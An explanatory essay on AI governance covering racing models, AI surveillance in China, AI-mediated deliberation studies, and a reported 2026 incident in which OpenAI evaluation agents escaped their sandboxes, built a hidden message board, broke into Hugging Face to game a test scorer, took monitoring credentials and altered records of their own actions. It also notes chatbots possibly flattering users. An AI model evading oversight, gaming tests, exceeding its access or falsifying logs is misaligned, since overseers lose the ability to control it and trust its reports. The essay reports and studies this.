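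Preventing people from using AI to seize power can't be left until more capable AI is available to help. Soldiers and officials may refuse to help a president stay in office illegally, but AI well short of superintelligence could take over enough of their work to make refusal much less effective. If the attempt succeeded, the president would also control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the constitution. Courts and legislatures therefore need to limit who may command automated forces before those forces exist.

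Some opportunities also disappear before superintelligence arrives. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which of them will get there first, both might agree that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources gives a country the same average share as a 20% chance of all of it, but most governments would prefer the guarantee because losing everything is much worse than getting only a part. Once one country has won, it no longer faces that risk and so loses this reason to share.

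Other preparations take a long time. Countries may need years to negotiate a treaty, and more intelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Political leaders usually serve terms of several years, so those who will make the important decisions may already be in office by the time AI can advise on choosing better leaders.

Leaders also may not follow good advice. Forethought points out that officials could already listen to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty, personal connections or political views. A superintelligent adviser might be easier to consult and harder to fool, but it would not make a minister want to hear bad news. It could even flatter the minister, depending on how its developers trained it.

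Whether people can postpone a repair depends less on how difficult it is than on who will control the AI that is supposed to help, and whether there will still be time to act. A government might reasonably wait for better AI to help simplify its planning laws, but protecting elections from an incumbent with privileged access to AI can't wait.

### Solving alignment first

Trusting later AI with any of these repairs requires technical alignment. Some people concerned with AI safety consider this the binding constraint, meaning that progress elsewhere achieves little until alignment is solved. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a country with excellent courts and honest officials will be no safer after building it than one with bad courts and corrupt officials.

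On this view, trying to improve institutions in general spreads effort too thin. Governments are enormous, and many people already try to improve them, so a few hundred more may make no visible difference. The same number of capable researchers could matter much more in a small technical field with one problem that clearly must be solved.

Improving the chance of finding an alignment method helps most when that is the least likely of the steps a good outcome requires. Suppose there are three steps: someone finds an alignment method, developers use it, and they aim it at goals that are good for people. If the chances are 20%, 60% and 60%, the chance of all three is 7.2%. Raising the first by ten percentage points increases the total to 10.8%, while raising either of the others by ten points increases it only to 8.4%. But if researchers have already made the first step 80% likely, ten more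 points on finding a method raise the total from 28.8% to 32.4%, while ten more on its use raise it to 33.6%. In practice, these improvements would not be equally easy to make, so someone choosing where to work also has to consider their difficulty.

The calculation also shows why a perfect method would not be enough. Developers may not use it if it is expensive and their competitors do without it. Anthropic's policy is some evidence of this. The company presents itself as unusually careful, yet it says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry unless others do too.

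Somebody must also choose an AI system's goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a system told to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, the system needs a rule for how certain it must be before it refuses. A perfect alignment method would make the system follow whichever rule its developers chose, even a bad one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the choice of rule matters in practice only if alignment works, but this shows that alignment is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

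People who put alignment first can answer that good institutions cannot supply an alignment method that nobody has found. A legislature can fund research, attract talented people and punish carelessness, but it cannot guarantee that the research will succeed by a certain date. They are right, which rules out any plan that relies on better government alone to make superintelligence safe.

But the calculation leaves out that institutions can prevent anyone from launching a system until researchers have found a method for aligning it. If institutions can do that reliably, researchers no longer have to race to solve alignment, and their slow progress becomes a reason to strengthen institutions. If rivals would continue anyway, a ban by one country gains little time, and the technical work becomes more urgent. People who disagree about alignment and institutions may therefore be disagreeing about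 whether everyone would keep to a joint pause.

Some institutional work is narrow and closely tied to alignment, so the choice is not just between technical research and reforming the whole of government. Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether each leading developer has made an adequate case that its systems are safe. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind those cases and be able to manipulate the evidence. The third parties would then need staff who could detect such manipulation.

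## Whether institutions determine how AI turns out

Supporters of a pause and opponents of a unilateral one, such as Amodei, both assume that institutions matter a great deal. Institutions might affect how recklessly developers compete, how governments use AI on their citizens, or how soon someone notices and stops a dangerous system. The evidence on competition comes mostly from a mathematical model, and the evidence on political use comes mainly from China. Oversight had a real test in 2026, when AI agents broke out of an evaluation at OpenAI and several institutions had to respond.

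### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of competition between developers, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

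Each team's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and if it is small, a team can easily win by cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

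Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But its AI is slightly more dangerous if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, and this lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or choose complete safety if that figure is above 1.

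If teams know only their own skill, the weaker ones take more risks to compensate. If they know everyone's, the most skilled team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, for example, a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up permits a safety level of 0.3. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
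|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', which is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be open about their progress. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only unskilled teams take risks and the most skilled of five teams is rarely unskilled.

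Institutions could change most of these quantities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. They also think that teams that coordinate could agree to be safer than they would be if they were competing. An inspector who reported whether a company's safeguards worked, but not how far the company had got, could provide some of the benefits of openness without speeding up the race.

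A law can also set a minimum safety level. In the top left of the table, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75. If a law requires both to choose at least 0.9, the risk falls from 25% to 10%, and each team's chance of building a successful AI rises from 37.5% to 45%. Both teams gain, although either would cheat if it could do so unnoticed.

The law helps even if it binds only one team, as long as the other knows about it. The free team's best choice is then about 0.84, because it needs to cut fewer corners to keep up, and the risk falls to about 13%. In the earlier example of two regulators, where a careful country's stop backfired, the careless country's risk was fixed, but here a team becomes more careful when its rival does. The bound team's chance of finishing first drops only from 50% to 46%, while a country that stopped for years would lose much more.

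This is an argument about what rational teams would do, and no one has measured *e* or *μ* for real companies. Anthropic has stopped promising to take certain precautions regardless of what its competitors do. That fits the model, but one company's policy can't confirm it. The model also assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe.

### Facial recognition and political control in China

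*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) tests whether AI and autocratic rule strengthen each other. It combines data on 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government procurement contracts and records of the software that AI companies produced.

After unrest in an area, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI. To find out whether it reduced unrest, the economists looked at what happened when the weather made protests more likely. Officials can't choose the weather, but they do choose where to buy these systems, and they buy them where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places that had bought a lot with places that had not would have been misleading. The same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that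 had bought less.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than in the two years before. They also developed more products for commercial customers and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to companies that did not win contracts. Government spending on repression therefore funded innovation that made further repression easier.

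The weather comparison is the most convincing part of the study, though it relies on news reports. If officials who buy cameras also become better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent calm is due to unreported protests. The study also covers only one technology in one country, so it can't show what a democratic government would have bought after similar unrest.

The same economists looked beyond China in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in imports of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technologies. This makes a general preference for Chinese goods a less likely explanation and suggests that governments wanted the technology for political control.

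Neither study supports the idea that more capable institutions always produce better results. Chinese local governments noticed unrest, chose a response and carried it out, apparently with some success. They were good at learning and acting, but they lacked accountability to the people they were watching, which belongs to the deciding function. Better forecasts and better-trained staff would probably make such a government's repression more efficient if nothing changed whose interests it served.

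### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. They got online, built a secret message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

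The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many of the agents already had the answer to their task, but thought an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

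People at OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the software repository the agents had been misusing, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders in charge of the repair did not know about the board or understand its significance, so the tests resumed and the agents built another one.

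OpenAI therefore failed at learning. Some of its employees had the necessary facts, but these didn't reach the people who could stop the tests. The company also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

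Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a day after an alert about its own systems. This modestly supports the tools-first position, since AI helped the victim notice something the developer had missed.

The correction worked, but it came late. OpenAI quarantined the model that had led the attack, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also changed who must respond to alerts and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI did all of this by choice. A company with a weaker safety culture or under greater commercial pressure might have repaired the servers and carried on.

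### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company instead of the planned two. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and learned much that OpenAI's customers and regulators could not have found out alone. For example, agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

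But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded its response and planned remedies, so the investigators could not judge how well the company had corrected itself. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR agreed on wording to mark the redactions and disclosed no important exceptions. METR received about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models and no other payment.

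METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but aviation accident investigators don't have to worry that an airline will stop inviting them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

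Two companies have since made outside access more regular. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

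Evaluators who are already inside a company do not have to wait for it to recognise an emergency and call them. In May, such an evaluator might have realised what the message board meant. That should improve learning, but bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR is a nonprofit that can do little except publish its findings if a company ignores them.

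### California's lawsuit

California has legal powers that METR lacks. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for information in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public.

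The investigation produced at least one new fact. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and similar material. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

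Legal liability is supposed to make companies careful in advance, but the money at stake in this suit may be too small to do that. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, about as much as METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth. A different way of counting violations could make the penalty far larger. The suit also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged conduct, and binding orders, which could matter more.

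Four months passed between the break-in and the lawsuit, which is fast for a court case but slow for AI development. The case is evidence that a state can investigate an AI company, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations, so it doesn't yet show that liability changes what such companies do.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, acted sooner and with much less publicity. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause.

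VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all three AI developers complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites sources who say they all did, Anthropic from October and Google from November. If they did, this is the clearest case of a public institution changing what leading AI developers work on.

Learning worked because the companies volunteered the information and the agency had people who could understand it. Deciding and acting also seem to have worked, at least for now. But the conditions were unusually good. Only a few companies had to agree, and the request covered one field, so none had to stop improving its models in general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly accepted that decisions about code-breaking research belong to the government.

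VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The weak point of this oversight is correcting mistakes, because voters and legislators can't easily challenge decisions they don't know about. The NSA is also considering rules that would give it the first look at significant findings, and because its work includes breaking codes, it has an interest in keeping some weaknesses secret. On the other hand, it issued a public warning about weak encryption sooner than the companies expected, which is some evidence that it put public security first on that occasion.

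### Whether technical difficulty matters more

All of this could be secondary if technical alignment is the main obstacle to a good outcome, and the 2026 incidents give that view some support. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies. These companies have different owners, managers and safety policies, so differences in governance can't be the main reason their agents misbehave.

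Institutions may still explain much of the damage. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company had these protections but did not use them in the test. A better-run organisation with the same models and knowledge could probably have prevented much of the harm.

There are two reasons not to rely on that too heavily. The estimates come from OpenAI, which made them after studying the attack and improving its monitoring. The agents were also beginning to attack oversight. They obtained credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, and some altered the record of their own actions. As agents get better at this, preventing harm will depend more on whether anyone knows how to monitor them reliably than on whether an organisation monitors them at all.

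The limit is clearer if we change the racing model so that the best known methods can achieve a safety level of only 0.6. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, when nobody knows any team's skill, both teams would choose 0.75 if they could, but can only reach 0.6. The risk is then 40%, and neither better relations between the teams nor regulation can reduce it while the race continues. With five teams, competition lowers safety to 0.3, so institutions could cut the risk from 70% to 40%. Only an institution able to stop the race could avoid the remaining 40%.

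### Why comparing countries does not settle it

It is hard to measure the effect of institutions by comparing AI harms in well-governed and badly governed countries, because well-governed countries also tend to be rich. Rich countries have more engineers, better computer security and more money for repairs.

Comparing countries with strong and weak institutions can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI causes serious harm in 10% of rich countries and 30% of poor ones, whatever their institutions. Suppose also that 16 of 20 rich countries have strong institutions, but only 4 of 20 poor countries do. Serious harm would then occur in 14% of countries with strong institutions and 26% of those with weak ones. Strong institutions appear to cut the risk almost in half, but they have no effect in this example, and the gap arises only because rich countries are more likely to have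 them.

Researchers can compare countries of similar wealth, but then they depend on a few unusual cases, such as the four rich countries with weak institutions. The comparison can also hide a real effect. If good courts and honest officials helped make a country rich, and that wealth then paid for better security, comparing it only with equally rich countries leaves out part of what its institutions achieved.

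Another problem with incident counts is that good institutions find more incidents. According to California, the public knew of 27 losses of control at OpenAI before investigators learned of more than 80. A country whose government never investigated would appear to have a safer AI industry. There are also hardly any countries to compare for the most capable systems, since the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China.

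*AI-tocracy* avoids much of this by comparing places within China, but those places all have the same national government, so the study can't measure the effect of replacing it. The American cases from 2026 show in detail how particular institutions behaved, but there is no similar country to compare them with where the same agents escaped under different rules.

### How much of the causal claim survives

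Institutions influence how AI turns out, and the evidence is strongest for oversight. At OpenAI, who was responsible for what and how much was monitored affected how long the agents went unnoticed. Three leading companies apparently stopped a line of research because a government agency asked them to. There is also good evidence that Chinese local governments bought AI to control unrest and that their purchases shaped what companies developed. The claim about competition is plausible but still rests mostly on theory.

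None of this shows that institutions *determine* the outcome. They would determine it only if good ones reliably led to safe AI, or could hold dangerous AI back until researchers knew how to make it safe. The NSA's request comes closest to holding AI back in this way, but it covered one field of research for a few months, and three companies could comply without giving up the race.

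## What AI-mediated deliberation experiments found

If institutions influence how AI turns out, it matters whether AI can improve them. One way it might do so is through AI-mediated deliberation, in which an AI system summarises people's views, drafts shared statements or guides their conversation.

Several countries, including France, Canada and Iceland, have held citizens' assemblies, in which small groups of randomly chosen residents discuss a controversial policy issue. But assemblies are slow and expensive, few people can take part, and some members talk much more than others. An AI mediator could in principle be cheap, quick and equally attentive to everyone.

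### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they named the Habermas Machine. The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who they say proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system copies a kind of mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. A group of about five people uses it as follows:

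1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by an election rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats the process so that the group has several statements to choose from.
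5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each person writes a private critique of that statement.
7. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, each person says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The researchers trained both models on data from earlier groups, the first on statements that people had rated highly and the second on the rankings people had given. This training seems to have helped, since the system did better than a larger, newer general-purpose model that had only written instructions to follow.

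### An election with three people

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are discussing whether their city should close its centre to cars. The first model drafts three statements. Statement A would close the centre completely, B would close it at weekends, and C would keep it open and improve the buses. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
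| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Carla | B | A | C |

Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. B wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. Ben and Carla prefer it to A, and Anna and Carla prefer it to C.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. With seven people, A might beat B by 5–2, B might beat C by 5–2, and C might beat A by 4–3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's victory over A has a strength of only 4, so A finishes ahead of C. By the same reasoning, A finishes ahead of B and wins. The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16 statements.

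In the critique round, Ben might object that Saturday is the busiest day at his shop in the centre. The model could then draft a version that closes the centre only on Sundays.

The first election is only as reliable as the predictions. If the second model wrongly predicts that Carla prefers A to B, A beats both others and the group may never see B. The participants then vote themselves, but only on the statements the system selected.

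### What happened in Britain

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents in total. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were trained and received a bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of cases and the mediator's in 44%. This shows only a modest advantage for the AI over amateurs who had an incentive to do well.

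Part of that advantage may come from length, since the AI's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. But participants still agreed more strongly with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

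The comparison with mediators left out the critique round. In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original in 64–68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so 50 groups also ranked statements from a version of the system that was not given their critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

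Tessler and colleagues measured how divided each group was by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's. A group split 4–1 scores 60, and a unanimous one scores 100. After deliberation, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

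Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any AI statements, and their groups became no less divided. So the shared statement probably helped, not just the exposure to other views. But these people didn't discuss anything either, so the experiment can't show that the Habermas Machine works better than ordinary conversation.

Participants' views also converged in much the same way in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Collecting private opinions and then proposing a common text may therefore matter more for this convergence than who writes the text. If so, the AI's main contribution is that it can write the text in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

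The initial statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to the minority's share of the group, and the revised statements gave them more weight. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The researchers used a language tool to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement, then calculated how much each side had influenced the statement's position. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions averaged +1 on this line and the minority's −1, the statement would move slightly towards the minority, from 0.42 to 0.28.

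People's own opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. So dissenters were likely to get a better text, but somewhat likely to have fewer people on their side by the end.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion across the groups moved in the same direction. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

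Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they discuss a policy, but this one did not. Participants changed their minds about prisons and asylum with no evidence beyond what their small group had written and the AI had put together. The changes may have been reasonable, but the experiment's design could not show whether they were.

### Deliberation without conversation

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that the procedure does not count as deliberation because the participants never talked to one another. They act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. He also objects that the system treats agreement as a necessary result, when people may find their positions irreconcilable and Habermas himself called consensus unattainable.

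His third complaint is about the agenda. A language model wrote the questions from 175 examples supplied by the researchers, who removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He accepts that a group could use the same system to discuss its own questions, so the complaint applies more to the experiments than to the tool.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter to *Science* by Spang and Coeckelbergh, raises a different problem. In the example about cars, the election gives Ben one vote out of three, although he might lose his business and the other two might lose only a parking space. Critiques give minorities extra weight, which could help Ben,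 but it would help a minority with nothing at stake just as much.

Several of the system's designers return to these questions in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They organise their answer around a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. A democratic process should treat people equally, include as many of them as possible and get them to think carefully, but improving any two of these usually makes the third harder.

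On equality, they acknowledge that the second model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, especially those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions. They also point out that the election rule is explicit, so anyone can inspect it or change it to give minorities more weight. This is an advantage over human mediators, whose reasons for choosing one wording over another may be unclear even to themselves.

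People can also vote insincerely. If Anna pretends to prefer C to B, each statement wins one comparison and loses one. B's certain victory becomes a three-way tie, which Anna's favourite could win. Volunteers discussing the voting age have little reason to do this, but lobbyists discussing a real law would have plenty.

Participation is the main attraction of AI mediation. In the 2026 paper's example, public consultation with patients, doctors and advocates helped to produce a better system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but it took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statement at every level for views that nobody had expressed, which would be easier than checking one summary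 of 1,000 opinions.

Repeated grouping has a known weakness, which is that a minority can decide the result. If every level simply followed its majority, 216 of 1,000 people would be enough, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning people to tables at random would make this very unlikely, but an organiser who chose who sat at each table could arrange it. The AI may also have to write something very bland to satisfy 1,000 people, and some of them may refuse to join a deliberation that AI runs.

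The designers concede most of the criticism about the quality of deliberation. They built the original system to combine opinions fairly and did not address whether those opinions were well informed. They propose adding balanced briefings, an AI expert that answers questions, and an assistant that helps people state their case, though they recognise that such an assistant could also lead people to a conclusion chosen in advance. They also accept that private, written mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and consider it an open question whether people need these to produce a good proposal and stick to it.

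Their answer to the complaint about agreement is more convincing. A shared statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which may give a parliament or a negotiating team a useful agenda. But the Habermas Machine still selects statements by how highly people are likely to rank them, so it would report a serious disagreement only if the people who disagreed were likely to favor a statement that described it.

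### Dividing money among charities

Another team at Google DeepMind put AI into live conversations and got a less encouraging result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately proposed how to split a budget among three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then made new proposals. The researchers scored consensus from 0 to 100 by how similar the proposals were. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

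In the smaller of two studies, 204 people tried facilitators based on three different AI models. In the larger one, 675 people had one round with no AI, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that watched for common failures, such as agreeing without giving reasons.

Neither kind of facilitator raised consensus significantly. The estimated effects were positive, so a small benefit is possible, but consensus had little room to rise because the median score after the first discussion was already 91. Groups also had a reason to agree even without a facilitator, because agreement gave them more say over the donations.

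Participants nevertheless preferred to have a facilitator, and those who cared most about the result were the least likely to choose a discussion without one. Many said the AI made sure everyone was heard, but participation was no more equal with it. The variance in how many messages the three members sent was 2.2 without AI, 2.4 with the summarising facilitator and 2.1 with the other, and none of these differences is meaningful. Participants also rated how heard they had felt straight after each round, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with it.

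In the smaller study, two of the three AI facilitators wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, about five times as many as the three human participants combined. Participants preferred these two models to the third, which wrote much less.

The most worrying result is that groups allocated less to the Global Fund for Women when an AI facilitated their discussion. Compared with discussions without AI, its average allocation was 5.5 percentage points lower with the failure-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. An equal split among the three charities would give each 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share.

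Nobody had told the AI facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. The transcripts suggest that they influenced the allocations through their summaries. When one member made an unusual proposal, the AI often repeated it in its summary, and the number then became a reference point for everyone else. For example, one member might suggest 10% for a charity and the other two might ignore it. If the AI then lists 10% among the options, the group may treat it as one end of a reasonable range and settle on a lower figure than it otherwise would have.

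Parisi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference by luck. But they report a less than one in a thousand chance of the drop at the Global Fund for Women arising by luck. Across 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is only about 2%.

The researchers did not include human facilitators, who might have influenced the groups just as much or more, reasoning that organisations rarely pay for a professional in a five-minute meeting. The study is therefore relevant to brief workplace discussions, but it is weak evidence about a citizens' assembly, which would have more time and much more disagreement.

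A biased human facilitator affects only the meetings that person runs, but if a thousand town councils use the same AI model, a small bias could push all of them in the same direction. The Habermas Machine's designers checked for this in their virtual assembly and found no significant link between the slant of the AI's statements and the direction in which opinions moved. This is reassuring, but their test could have missed a small effect.

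### Talking to a chatbot about politics

People who discuss politics with a chatbot often do so alone. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied how these conversations change opinions. Because a change of opinion may come from manipulation or from learning, the paper used the deliberative poll as a standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the same survey before and afterwards. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, there is less reason to suspect manipulation.

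Researchers assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six leading models and one of 12 topics, such as taxes, voting rules, energy policy and how chatbots should behave. The topics included 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, while the rest talked to it about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation changed their views. On average, participants' opinions on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as in the earlier polls, while conversations about travel had no such effect. The six models influenced people in very similar ways, even though participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

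Unlike the polls, the conversations with AI did not bring people closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the conversations. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, although not significantly more than among the people who had talked about travel.

A group's opinion can shift in one direction without becoming less polarised. Suppose one person rates a proposal 4 out of 10 and another rates it 6. If both end at 6, the average rises by one point and they now agree. If the first stays at 4 and the second moves to 8, the average rises by the same amount, but they are twice as far apart as before.

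Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which a political opponent in a face-to-face discussion would not do, but they did not test this explanation. Their standard also has limits, because experts decide what information goes into a deliberative poll, and a chatbot could disagree with the poll's result because the chatbot has better information.

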